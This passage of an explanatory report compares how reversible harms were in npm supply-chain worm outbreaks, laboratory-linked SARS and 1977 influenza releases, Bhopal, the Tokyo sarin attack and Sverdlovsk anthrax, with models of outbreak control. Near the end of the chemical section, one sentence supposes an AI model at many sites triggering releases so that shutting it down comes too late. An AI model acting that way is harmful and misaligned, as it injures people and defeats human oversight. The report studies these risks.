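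| Time on 11 May (UTC) | Event | Time since first infected version |
|---|---|---|
| 19:20 | First infected versions appear on npm | 0 |
| 19:26 | Second set appears | 6 minutes |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the attack | 30 minutes |
| About 20:00 | TanStack starts to respond | 40 minutes |
| About 20:30 | TanStack asks npm's security team to remove the files | 70 minutes |
| About 21:00 | TanStack knows the full extent and starts marking the versions as unsafe | 100 minutes |
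| Later that evening | npm removes the files | Not recorded |

TanStack's summary gives a detection time of about 20 minutes, but its timeline shows 30 minutes from the first set and 24 from the second. All of these times are short compared with the two days in November. But TanStack had no alert of its own, and it considers itself lucky that the attack caused visible failures.

The response took longer than the detection. npm does not let developers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so TanStack could not remove most of the infected versions itself. For a time, only npm, as the central operator, could remove them everywhere, and people could still install them while TanStack waited for npm's security team.

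The attacker published the 84 versions in two batches within six minutes, so that interval is not an observed doubling time. The number of people who installed them is unknown. *Mini Shai-Hulud worm turns public, NCC Group warns* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the wider campaign reached more than 170 npm packages, which together had over 518 million downloads a week. Most of those downloads would have been of clean versions, so the figure shows how many installations the worm could have reached but is weak evidence of how many it did.

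Even 30 minutes was too long for the software company Grafana Labs, whose systems ran the malicious code at 19:21, one minute after the first infected versions appeared. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the company replaced the credentials it believed the worm had stolen but missed one.

An attacker used that credential three days later and began copying the company's code at 13:28 on 14 May. The security team learned of a ransom demand at 08:30 on 16 May, 43 hours after the copying began. By 23:23 on 17 May it had suspended or replaced every credential the attacker might have reached. The company then scanned 1,200 collections of code for tampering, and outside investigators finished their own check on 18 June.

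Grafana Labs found no changes to its code and no unauthorised access to the systems that its customers use. It refused to pay the ransom. It could replace the stolen credential, but nobody could make the attacker give up the copied code and business information. The missed credential let the attacker back in after the company thought the incident was over, just as a missed copy undermines the recall of a worm.

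Clean-up could also destroy data. According to the security company Akamai, cancelling a stolen credential could cause the version released that May to delete the victim's files. Cancelling stolen credentials is the usual first step victims take to protect themselves, and those without a backup could lose data by doing so.

### Why removal did not prevent new outbreaks

Slammer survived because infected machines kept sending it, whereas Shai-Hulud came back because people released it again. The day after the TanStack attack, Akamai found what appeared to be the worm's source code in new public GitHub repositories. Even if npm had removed every infected package, a saved copy of that code could sit inactive until somebody ran it and started another outbreak.

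The 2026 outbreaks varied widely in size. In February, researchers found at least 19 packages infected with a similar worm, and npm removed them after a private warning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*. The security team Unit 42 lists two campaigns in April, two more waves in May and an attack on 1 June on at least 32 packages linked to the software company Red Hat. Unit 42 adds that imitators have made it harder to tell who is behind a given attack.

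An August worm called ChainDrop was larger and compromised at least 868 packages in 1,381 versions. TechRadar's headline, *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, counts versions as packages, the same confusion as in September 2025. By October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) described such attacks as ordinary.

The clearest test of whether removal had lasted came in September 2026. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Aikido found an unchanged version of the worm from May in four new npm releases, after a gap of 111 days. In May, attackers had published 639 malicious versions within an hour. The registry had since added a malware scan, but the old code got past it.

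A central operator therefore makes it easier to end an outbreak, because it can block uploads and delete infected packages for everyone. It has much less power to prevent the next one, because it cannot delete the code from an attacker's computer, make stolen information secret again or be sure that every victim has replaced every credential.

### Slowing the spread before the next outbreak

GitHub has responded partly by slowing publication and installation. It reports that since May 2026 developers can require a person to approve each new version before npm releases it. In June it began restricting important accounts for 72 hours after certain changes, to give the real owner time to recover a stolen account. In July its automatic update tool began waiting three days by default before suggesting a new version. Security fixes are exempt because delaying them would leave known flaws open.

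A three-day wait is longer than the detection delay in either November 2025 or May 2026. With that wait in place, a programmer who relied on the update tool would probably not have received the infected versions, provided npm had removed them in time. The wait would not have protected anyone who installed a new version directly. The option to require approval for releases also does not protect projects that don't use it.

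The wait helps only if someone examines the new version in the meantime. GitHub scans every version for malware, but a person confirms each finding before the company acts on it. Developers publish more than 30,000 packages a day on npm, and GitHub points out that a false alarm rate of even 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases. The three-day wait gives a person time to review an alarm before the worm can reach users of the update tool. People who install new versions at once are still exposed during the review.

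## Two viruses linked to laboratories: SARS in 2004 and influenza in 1977

A contagious virus spreads between people much as a worm spreads between machines. Without a vaccine, health authorities can do little except isolate infected people until they recover. How well that works depends heavily on the virus. In 2004, SARS infected people at a Beijing laboratory, and the outbreak ended after nine officially recorded cases. In 1977, a type of influenza that had vanished twenty years earlier reappeared, spread around the world and circulated for three decades. It probably came from a laboratory too, but researchers still disagree about how.

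### SARS: six laboratory infections, one of which spread

SARS, or severe acute respiratory syndrome, is a lung disease that emerged in southern China in November 2002. It reached 29 countries, which reported more than 8,000 cases and 774 deaths. On 5 July 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that SARS had stopped spreading between people (*Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS*). Beijing had the largest outbreak, with 2,521 probable cases (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2004, *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome, Beijing, 2003*).

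Laboratories confirmed 17 more infections after the announcement, 13 of them linked to laboratories. Six of those 13 people worked in a laboratory, and the other seven were all contacts of one of those six.

*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) describes each case. A student in Singapore caught SARS in August 2003 and exposed 84 people, none of whom caught the disease. A researcher in Taiwan became infected that December and then flew to a conference. Officials quarantined 74 or 95 of his contacts, depending on the account. The other four cases were people who worked at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing.

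One of the four, a graduate student who did not work with the SARS virus, went into hospital with pneumonia in March 2004. She had travelled by train while ill. Her mother cared for her, caught the disease and died. A nurse also caught it from the student and infected five more people. These eight people and a postdoctoral researcher from the same institute, who had caught the virus separately, make up the nine official cases.

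Health officials recognised the outbreak in April, when they learned of the nurse's illness, some weeks after the student entered hospital. By the end of the month they had quarantined 747 people, about 83 for each official case, though unofficial counts of those quarantined exceed a thousand. The WHO announced on 18 May that the outbreak was contained, so the exposure time was roughly two months.

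Investigators later found that two more students at the institute had caught SARS in February. Both had been in hospital at the time and neither infected anyone else, but officials did not confirm the infections until antibody tests in May. Dhawan and colleagues suspect that the institute knew sooner and did not say so. If either student had infected a nurse, the disease could have been spreading for weeks before anyone looked for it.

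### Influenza: from a few Chinese cities to the whole world

H1N1, a subtype of influenza, circulated among people until 1957, when another subtype replaced it. In May 1977 scientists in China found it again almost simultaneously in Tientsin, Liaoning and Jilin. The Soviet Union was the first country to report it to the WHO, and the epidemic became known as the "Russian flu".

The date of that report is uncertain. Dhawan and colleagues put it in September 1977, while *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* gives December and dates the first identified Russian case to 1 November. The virus was therefore reported internationally four to seven months after it was first found. China's own reports followed in May 1978.

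The virus spread faster in some places than in others. In Liaoning it spread from May to October, which is slow for a new influenza. In the Soviet Union, health officials detected it in Moscow in November and had reported cases across the whole country by the end of the month, according to Discover's *Preparing for a pandemic that never came ended up setting off another*. In February 1978 it reached the US Air Force Academy in Colorado, where 3,280 cadets, 76% of the total, fell ill within nine days. The academy suspended all training for the first time because of influenza.

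Most of those who fell ill were 26 or younger. Older people had been exposed to the virus in the 1950s and still had some immunity. The death rate was about 5 in 100,000, slightly below the 6 in 100,000 of an ordinary influenza season. Estimates of the worldwide death toll vary widely.

Nobody stopped the 1977 virus. It kept circulating as one of the seasonal strains until a different H1N1 virus appeared in 2009, according to *Animal models for the risk assessment of viral pandemic potential*. It circulated for about 32 years, compared with two months for the Beijing outbreak.

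### How the 1977 virus got out

The main evidence for a laboratory origin is genetic. The 1977 virus was nearly identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza changes constantly as it spreads, so a virus that had circulated unnoticed since the 1950s should have been quite different by 1977. Pielke recalls in *The Original Pandemic Lab Leak Debate* that the influenza researcher Edwin Kilbourne wondered whether the virus had been "in a deep freeze".

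In *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, Rozo and Gronvall (2015) compare three explanations for how the virus could have reached the public if someone had stored it.

- **A laboratory accident.** This fits the genetic evidence. But the WHO ruled it out at the time, after laboratories in China and the Soviet Union told it that they had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for years. Those laboratories had an obvious interest in saying so. A harder fact to explain is that the virus turned up in three places at almost the same time, which does not suggest a single accident.
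- **A vaccine trial.** Both countries were testing live influenza vaccines in the 1960s and 1970s, and an outbreak of swine influenza at a US Army base in 1976 had revived interest in H1N1. Some samples from 1977 also had a trait typical of weakened vaccine strains. The virologist C. M. Chu, a former director of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, privately told a colleague that the virus came from trials on several thousand military recruits.
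- **Deliberate release.** The Soviet Union had a large biological weapons programme, and the virus mostly infected people of military age. Experts do not believe that the programme seriously pursued influenza as a weapon, however, and Rozo and Gronvall consider this explanation unlikely.

They conclude that a vaccine trial is the most plausible explanation. Chu's remark is second-hand and no records of such a trial have been found, so the conclusion rests on several consistent pieces of circumstantial evidence.

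The disagreement that followed was partly about what counts as a laboratory accident. Rozo and Gronvall had written that a laboratory accident had probably never led to a global epidemic. Furmanski (2015), in *The 1977 H1N1 influenza virus reemergence demonstrated gain-of-function hazards*, objected that by their own account the virus came from a laboratory and nobody meant to release it. He thought it hardly mattered which laboratory was responsible. Rozo and Gronvall (2015) replied that giving an inadequately weakened virus to thousands of soldiers is different from a single escape. Both sides were arguing about whether the United States should fund gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new traits such as the ability to spread more easily, and 1977 was a useful precedent for opponents of that research.

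That quarrel has influenced how publications explain the virus's origin. Rozo and Gronvall collected 41 publications that took a position on the origin and found that "laboratory accident" became the most common explanation as the funding debate grew. Dhawan and colleagues still present an accidental release as settled fact, which the evidence does not establish.

Later work has strengthened the case that the 1977 virus came from a laboratory, but has not settled how it reached people. Burke and Schleunes (2024), in *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic*, set out a chronology that links the virus to the vaccine effort of 1976. Kalyar (2024), in *Origin of the H1N1 (Russian influenza) pandemic of 1977*, scored the outbreak 37 out of 60 on a tool for assessing suspicious outbreaks, which indicates an unnatural origin but is "not definitive".

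In March 2026 a genetic study found that the 1977 virus had changed in a way typical of laboratory strains, a pattern the researchers saw in almost none of the other pandemics they examined. Joel Wertheim, one of the researchers, said the cause was possibly a failed vaccine trial (Newswav, *Many pandemic viruses emerged naturally*). Gronvall made the same argument to The New York Times (2026). In the Times article, the disease ecologist James Lloyd-Smith cautioned that samples usually capture only a fraction of a virus's evolution.

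The route matters because it determines how many people were infected at the start. The Beijing outbreak began with one student. If the 1977 epidemic began with, say, 4,000 recruits, it started about twelve doublings further along, when isolating a few patients could no longer have ended it.

### Why isolation works for SARS and fails for influenza

The starting numbers explain only part of the difference, because the viruses also differ in when an infected person becomes infectious. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) calculates how much this timing affects whether an outbreak can be controlled.

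They use the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the value of R when nobody is immune or has taken countermeasures. They also use θ (theta), the share of transmission from people who don't yet have symptoms or never develop them.

Suppose that everyone who develops symptoms is isolated perfectly and at once. Each infected person would have infected R₀ others, and the isolation prevents all of those infections except the share θ that happens without symptoms. The outbreak dies out if what remains is less than one infection per person:

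θ × R₀ < 1, or θ < 1/R₀

With an R₀ of 4, for example, perfect isolation works only if less than a quarter of transmission happens without symptoms.

Real isolation is imperfect. Let q be the share of infections after symptoms that isolation prevents. The infections without symptoms still happen, and so does a share 1 − q of the rest. The condition becomes

R₀ × (1 − q + qθ) < 1

For SARS, Fraser and colleagues estimated R₀ at 2 to 4 and θ below 11%. Even with the highest value of each, perfect isolation leaves 4 × 0.11 = 0.44 new infections per case. Isolation that is 90% effective leaves about 0.8, still below the one at which an outbreak can sustain itself. Isolation that is 75% effective leaves 1.33, so the outbreak grows.

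They estimate that θ for pandemic influenza lies between 30% and 50%. If R₀ were 3, perfect isolation would leave between 0.9 and 1.5 new infections per case, so it might barely work or might fail. Isolation that was 90% effective would leave between 1.1 and 1.65 and would fail across the whole range.

The table gives the highest R₀ at which isolation alone can still end an outbreak, calculated from the condition above.

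| Disease and assumed θ | Perfect isolation | 90% effective | 75% effective | Estimated R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 11% | 9.1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2 to 4 |
| Smallpox, 20% | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 4 to 10 |
| Influenza, 30% | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | Below 21 |
| Influenza, 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | Below 21 |

The last column is the least reliable one for influenza. The upper limit of 21 comes from a 1978 outbreak of H1N1 in a boys' boarding school. Boys who sleep, eat and study together infect each other far more easily than people in an ordinary town, so the figure for the general population was probably much lower. Fraser and colleagues give no lower limit for a new strain. If R₀ were only 1.5, isolation that was 75% effective would be enough in theory.

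In practice, influenza leaves too little time to isolate anyone. Symptoms appear after about two days, and people are infectious for three or four. If an office worker feels feverish at noon and stays until the end of the day, much of the time in which isolation could help has already passed. SARS patients, by contrast, carry the most virus between 5 and 10 days after they fall ill. Late in the 2003 Hong Kong outbreak, patients were still taking two days or more to reach hospital, yet the outbreak ended. Fraser and colleagues count all transmission before isolation as part of θ, so every delay in isolating patients raises θ.

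Speed matters in another way as well. Fraser and colleagues estimate the doubling time from the generation time, which is the average interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes:

doubling time ≈ 0.69 × generation time / (R₀ − 1)

For influenza, they use a generation time of about 3 days, so an R₀ of 2 gives a doubling time of roughly 2 days. For SARS, they place peak infectiousness about 9 days after infection. If we use that as the generation time and keep R₀ at 2, cases double in a little over 6 days.

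Contact tracing can make up for some transmission without symptoms, because officials find and quarantine people before they fall ill. It was a major part of controlling the outbreak in Beijing. For influenza, Fraser and colleagues predict that control would remain very difficult even if officials isolated and traced 90% of people, since many contacts would have infected others before officials reached them. HIV is harder still by this measure, with a θ above 80%, because people can transmit it for years before they become ill.

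The coronavirus that causes Covid-19 tested the theory. In a 2026 review, *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues name its spread by people without symptoms as a key reason it still circulates while SARS does not.

However, a single figure for θ can mislead. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* shows that θ changes during an outbreak. When officials get better at isolating the sick, they prevent more of the infections that would happen after symptoms appear, so the share that happens without symptoms rises even though control has improved. The condition therefore requires values of θ and R₀ from the same point in the outbreak, preferably the start.

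### How long outbreaks go unnoticed

Fraser and colleagues assume that health authorities already know about the disease and are looking for it, which is often not the case. A form of the bird influenza H5N1 spread from farm to farm among dairy cattle in the United States before anyone recognised it. Genetic analysis suggests that the virus passed from wild birds to cattle once, between October 2023 and January 2024, according to *Risk posed by the HPAI virus H5N1, Eurasian lineage goose/Guangdong clade 2.3.4.4b*. The first detection came on 25 March 2024, between 8 and 25 weeks later.

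The virus kept spreading after it was recognized. By 4 March 2025 it had infected at least 989 herds in 17 states, according to *Phylogenetic analysis of H5N1 influenza viruses isolated from dairy cattle in Texas*.

The United States has since introduced routine milk testing, which does not depend on a farmer noticing a sick cow. In December 2025 the testing found an infected herd in Wisconsin that farmers might otherwise have missed altogether, because the cows showed no illness and gave as much milk as before. Even so, the herd had probably been infected for several weeks by then, according to *Isolation and characterization of a clade 2.3.4.4b genotype D1.1 H5N1 virus*.

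Human outbreaks measured against the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification and response tend to be detected faster. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* reports that officials in Liberia detected 97 of 134 events on time between January 2024 and June 2025. Detection took a median of 6 days and at most 69. The median was 4 days for mpox, which made up most of the events, and 7 days for Lassa fever.

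Respiratory infections are the most relevant outbreaks for a comparison with SARS and influenza. In Thailand, officials detected 87% of these outbreaks on time but notified the responsible authority on time in only 60%, and they met all three targets, for detection, notification and response, in 45%, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*. Notification was the weak step, although it has a one-day target and requires only a report.

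These results probably overstate how well the countries did. The Thai figure for all three targets covers only the 53% of respiratory outbreaks with complete dates, and the others may well have been handled slowly. Liberia left four events out of its figures because laboratory confirmation took so long. South Sudan's early records were poor. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* found complete dates for only two of the nine earlier outbreaks to which officials applied the target in retrospect, compared with seven of the nine outbreaks after the country adopted it in August 2023.

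Even a response that meets the target would come much too late for some diseases. At the doubling times calculated above, SARS cases would grow about fivefold in the 15 days the target allows, and influenza cases about 150-fold.

### Most releases go no further

Most outbreaks die out or are small enough to contain, so a virus's escape is not always irreversible. For example, five of the six people who caught SARS in a laboratory infected nobody.

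This pattern is typical of SARS, where a few people cause most of the infections. *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology* uses figures from Singapore's 2003 outbreak, in which each patient infected 1.63 others on average. Under the standard statistical model, those figures imply that about two in three patients infected no one. A new chain of infection can therefore die out by chance even when the average is above one.

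The chance that an outbreak dies out by itself falls as cases accumulate. The same study estimates that it drops below 1 in 1,000 after about 27 infections for SARS in Singapore, and after about 9 for a mild form of smallpox that a laboratory in Birmingham, England, released in 1966. Doctors did not recognise the smallpox until around the 45th case, when a full epidemic was already under way. When smallpox escaped in the same city in 1978, officials quickly isolated the first patient and the one person she had infected, and it spread no further.

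The Beijing outbreak of 2004 infected eight people in a single chain, well below the figure for Singapore, so chance may have helped end it. Thompson and colleagues warn against mistaking an outbreak that fades out by chance for one that people have brought under control, because the next outbreak may not fade. The 1977 virus would not have faded out by chance if it began with thousands of recruits.

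Broader counts of laboratory accidents support the objection. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. Dhawan and colleagues list 70 known leaks since 1901, of which 56 caused cases in the community. Apart from 1977, none is known to have started a global epidemic. The origin of Covid-19 is unresolved. The WHO's advisory group considers spread from animals the best-supported explanation but could not rule out a laboratory origin because it did not receive all the information it requested.

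Contagion alone does not make a release irreversible. Whether people can still contain it depends on R₀, θ, the number of initial infections and how soon somebody notices. These questions do not arise for a non-contagious agent such as anthrax, because its victims do not infect others.

But even if each leak is unlikely to start a global epidemic, the risk grows with the number of leaks. If each had a 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 70 leaks would start an epidemic would be about 50%. The 1% is illustrative, since nobody knows the real figure, and it surely differs greatly between viruses. A laboratory's long record of harmless accidents is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

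### What it takes to recall a virus

Recalling a virus that has spread widely means finding or blocking every chain of infection. People have done this for only one human disease, smallpox. A vaccine had existed since 1796, but the WHO did not begin its intensified eradication campaign until 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

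Smallpox was unusually suited to this. It had no animal host, and survivors and vaccinated people were immune for years. Its rash made patients easy to recognise, and they passed on little of the disease before the rash appeared. Fraser and colleagues estimate θ at between 0 and 20%. With an R₀ of up to 10, isolation alone could still fail, as the table shows, so health workers also traced patients' contacts and vaccinated them. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* simulated this strategy and found that the epidemic grew larger when patients were more infectious just before the rash.

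Even a successful recall leaves copies behind. The smallpox virus that escaped in Birmingham in 1978 came from a laboratory's stock, almost a year after the last natural case. SARS returned after July 2003, both from laboratories and in four people in Guangdong who had no link to one. H1N1 influenza returned in 1977 after a twenty-year absence. In each case, the virus had stopped circulating in people but survived in storage or in animals. The worm posed the same problem, because people still had saved copies of its code after the registry deleted it.

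Influenza would be far harder to eradicate than smallpox was. Related viruses live in wild birds and pigs, so ending every human infection would not remove the source. The virus also keeps changing, which weakens people's immunity from earlier infections or vaccines.

Vaccines can still prevent a great deal of harm, though often without ending the spread. To push R below 1, the share of people protected against infection has to exceed 1 − 1/R₀, which is 75% for an R₀ of 4. Suppose a vaccine prevents 60% of infections and 90% of deaths, and everyone receives it. Each case still leads to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 new ones, so the virus keeps circulating, but the vaccine prevents nine in ten of the deaths the virus would have caused among the people exposed to it.

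Thompson and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "under control". Officials may aim to eliminate a disease within a region, keep R below 1, or just keep the number of severe cases tolerable. Covid-19 may now be under control in the last sense wherever vaccination has made severe illness less common, although the virus is still spreading.

The 1977 influenza epidemic was mild, probably mainly because most people over 26 had some immunity left over from the 1950s. The virus still reached every continent where young people lived close together, and it returned each winter for the next three decades. It disappeared only when another influenza virus replaced it.

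## Chemical and anthrax releases: severe harm that does not spread

Poison gas, unlike the influenza virus of 1977, does not pass from one victim to the next. This limits the harm a gas release can do, but a release can still kill more people than an epidemic. By the Indian government's count, the gas leak at Bhopal in December 1984 killed 5,295 people, nearly seven times as many as the SARS epidemic of 2002–03 killed worldwide.

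Bounded harm can leave less time to correct a mistake than harm that multiplies. The chemical release at Bhopal left less time than either SARS or influenza did.

### Bhopal: two hours of warning and 90 minutes of gas

At about 11 pm on 2 December 1984, a worker at a pesticide plant in Bhopal noticed a small leak of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, and rising pressure in a storage tank. The main release began around 1 am, according to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005). *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1* estimates that about 40 tons escaped over 90 minutes. Amnesty International (2024) gives about 27 tonnes, a figure from the investigation by Union Carbide, the American company that controlled the plant's operator.

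The staff therefore knew that something was wrong two hours before most of the gas escaped, but they could do little because the plant's main safety systems were out of use. The public siren did not sound continuously until about 2:15 am, when most of the gas was already in the air. On the higher estimate, the leak ended only when the tank was almost empty.

Estimates of the death toll from the leak range from 2,660 to 30,000. The official figures roughly doubled over the years. The Supreme Court of India set them out in *Union of India & Ors. versus M/S. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023), when it refused to increase a 1989 compensation settlement. The estimate of 30,000 appears in *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure*, a study of people whose mothers survived the leak.

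| Deaths | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2,660 | Government figure in 1988 | Supreme Court of India |
| About 3,000 | Assumed in the 1989 settlement | Supreme Court of India |
| 3,800 | Immediate deaths | Broughton |
| 5,295 | Government figure in its request to increase the settlement | Supreme Court of India |
| Up to 10,000 | First three days | Amnesty International |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | Premature deaths over the next two decades | Broughton |
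| At least 22,000 | All deaths up to 2024 | Amnesty International |
| Up to 30,000 | Deaths in the region | *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* |

Much of the disagreement is about which later deaths the gas caused. Nobody is likely to settle it, because many residents fled the city for good and researchers lost track of them. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* adds that nobody measured people's exposure at the time or set up a structured programme to follow their health.

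The severity of the injuries is also disputed. Official records list 568,292 injured people, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*. The government classed 527,894 cases as minor, more than ten times the number assumed in the settlement. But Amnesty International writes that more than half a million people still have some degree of permanent injury. Both can be true only if many of the injuries classed as minor are permanent.

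Distance and wind limited the toll. The gas reached about 7 km from the plant, and exposure fell roughly with distance. Most of those who died immediately lived in a poor, crowded settlement next to the plant. Medical care helped less than it might have, because the city had too few doctors and hospital beds and no emergency plan for mass casualties. Hospital staff also did not know exactly which gas it was or what it did.

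The gas also harmed people who were not yet born. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* reports that about half of the women in the first three months of pregnancy miscarried. Amnesty International cites research that found stunted growth and birth defects in many children of exposed parents. In some cases the harm reached these children through their parents, but harm that passes only from parent to child cannot spread through a population as an infection can.

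### Tokyo: a limited exception among rescuers

During the morning rush hour on 20 March 1995, members of the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo underground trains. *Modelling Mass Casualty Decontamination Systems Informed by Field Exercise Data* reports that the gas reached 15 stations within minutes, killed 12 people and made about 5,500 ill. Police figures in *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* are higher, at 13 deaths and 6,226 reported injuries.

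Thousands of people in the crowds were within reach of the gas, but most of them escaped serious injury. Byers (2014), in *Deliberate chemical attack*, counts 54 people with severe injuries and 980 with moderate ones, while more than 5,000 sought help. The attackers released a tiny quantity of sarin compared with the tons of gas that escaped at Bhopal.

Sarin that clung to some of the victims also poisoned hospital staff who treated them. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack* describes 15 cases among clinicians at a hospital that received 85 contaminated patients. Six of the clinicians needed atropine, a drug used against nerve agents. For six hours, until sarin was confirmed, the staff treated patients without knowing what the poison was.

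Fifteen cases from 85 patients is about 0.18 per patient, far below the reproduction number of 1 that an infection needs to keep spreading. Sarin also doesn't multiply in the body as a virus does, so a patient can pass on only part of what is already on their skin and clothes. Rescuers are still in danger. *Risks to emergency medical responders at terrorist incidents* cites a study that found 17 medical workers in the United States injured by contaminated patients over three years.

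### Sverdlovsk: a living agent that behaved like a gas

Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals. In April and May 1979 it killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) concluded that the victims had breathed in anthrax spores that escaped from a military laboratory in the city on 2 April.

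Their main evidence was a map of where the victims had been that week. Of the 66 patients whose homes and workplaces the researchers knew, 60 lived or worked in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle died in villages up to 50 km away along the same line. The wind blew in that direction for most of 2 April and seldom did again that month.

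Meselson and colleagues traced 66 people who died and 11 who survived. The Soviet account gave 96 cases and 64 deaths. Dhawan and colleagues mention witnesses who spoke of about 105 deaths and an article that put the number as high as a thousand. The KGB, the Soviet secret police, had taken the hospital records, so Meselson and colleagues relied on a list the government had used to compensate families and checked it against gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews. Their count of deaths is probably close to complete, at least for those the government acknowledged, but they surely missed some survivors because nobody had compiled a similar list of them. The 86% death rate among the patients they traced is therefore probably too high.

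No patient is known to have infected anyone else, so the reproduction number was effectively zero. In a city of 1.2 million people, almost all the cases came from the strip that the wind had crossed. Most people in that strip stayed well. At a ceramics factory there with about 1,500 daytime workers, between 1% and 2% fell ill.

The category "biological" therefore does not separate harms that spread from harms that do not. It groups anthrax with SARS and influenza, although an anthrax release is more like a gas leak, and it excludes computer worms, which spread as biological viruses do.

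Unlike the gas at Bhopal, the anthrax made people ill over nearly six weeks, from 4 April to 15 May, although they had breathed in the spores on a single day. Doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the release, and by the end of that day at least 21 people had died. But at least 27 of the 66 who died had no symptoms until after 11 April, according to the case list that Meselson and colleagues published. Antibiotics might have saved some of them if given before they fell ill. Those who died lived for only three days on average after their symptoms began.

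Medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households. From mid-April, clinics offered a vaccine to 59,000 people in the worst-affected district, and about 80% had at least one dose. Nobody knows how many lives this saved. Other measures, such as burning uninspected meat at checkpoints, fitted the official explanation better than the real one. If the military had told doctors on 2 April what had escaped and which way the wind was blowing, they could have started treating people in the strip two days before the first recorded case.

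### Time during a release and time before the next one

At Bhopal, the stock M was about 40 tons and the rate r averaged about 4.4 tons every ten minutes. If the flow was steady, stopping the leak after 45 minutes would have kept half of the gas in the tank, while stopping it after two hours would have kept none. People had longer to respond than with the Slammer worm, but those living beside the plant had only as long as the gas took to reach them.

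So a single fast release doesn't leave time to correct a mistake, even when the harm is bounded. In Sverdlovsk, the delay before anthrax symptoms gave doctors some time to treat people, but the exposure had already happened. People died in all three cases, and many survivors had lasting injuries. The Tokyo researchers began studying survivors five years after the attack and still found effects.

A bounded harm leaves time to act before the next release. After the leak at Bhopal, the plant still held enough methyl isocyanate to feed another leak. The operators restarted production to use it up, and many frightened residents fled the city. The Indian parliament had years to change the law. It passed an Environment Protection Act in 1986, according to *Establishing the National Institute for Research in Environmental Health, India*, and changed the law on factories in 1987. Rules on planning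 for chemical accidents followed in 1996. Broughton argues, however, that economic growth continued to take priority over enforcing such laws.

This time is useful only if somebody acts during it. Nine months before the Tokyo attack, Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the city of Matsumoto. *Modelling Mass Casualty Decontamination Systems Informed by Field Exercise Data* reports seven deaths among about 600 people affected, while *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* reports eight deaths and about 660 injuries. The harm in Matsumoto stopped growing without intervention, but Aum Shinrikyo remained free to attack again.

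### When many releases add up

Several releases can together do as much harm as something that spreads. Suppose each release harms 1,000 people. The table compares three scenarios (one release, forty releases on consecutive days, and forty on the same day) with a harm that starts with one person and doubles every three days.

| Day | One release | One a day, up to forty | Forty at once | Spreading harm |
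|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 | 32 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 1,024 |
| 45 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 32,768 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 1,048,576 |

If health officials stop the outbreak on day 30, it will have harmed about as many people as a single release and far fewer than forty. If it keeps spreading, it overtakes the forty releases combined on about day 46 and has harmed 26 times as many people as they have by day 60. Overtaking four hundred releases would take only about ten days longer than overtaking forty. Repeated releases can therefore rival a spreading harm only if people stop the spread early.

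Stopping the cause prevents further releases only if they are spread out over time. If responders discover the cause on day 15 and end it immediately, they prevent 25 of the daily releases and spare 25,000 people. If all forty releases happen together, responders have none left to prevent. The Tokyo attack, with sarin on five trains at once, was a small example. An AI model that controlled equipment at many sites could cause the same problem on a larger scale, because shutting it down after the first release would help only if it had not already triggered the others.

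### Bhopal's polluted water: decades in which to act

The gas cleared, but the people of Bhopal still live with polluted soil and groundwater. Amnesty International traces most of this pollution to the plant's routine operations, spills and dumped waste rather than to the gas leak. It cites company letters that mention leaks from the plant's waste ponds in the early 1980s. Between 1990 and 2013, Indian research institutes and government agencies carried out 16 studies of the area and found toxic chemicals and heavy metals up to 3.5 km from the plant and more than 30 metres underground. Amnesty International maps polluted groundwater in 42 communities.

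This harm is also bounded, but the chemicals escape slowly from a large stock, so it can continue for decades and grows with every year people drink the water. Ten hours was already too late to act on the gas, but removing the waste even after ten years would have prevented much of the exposure.

Even so, the clean-up has been slow. A Bhopal resident went to court in 2004 to have the waste removed. Contractors finished burning 337 tonnes of it in June 2025, which left about 900 tonnes of ash, according to Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy*. Amnesty International reported in 2024 that thousands of tonnes more were buried in and around the site.

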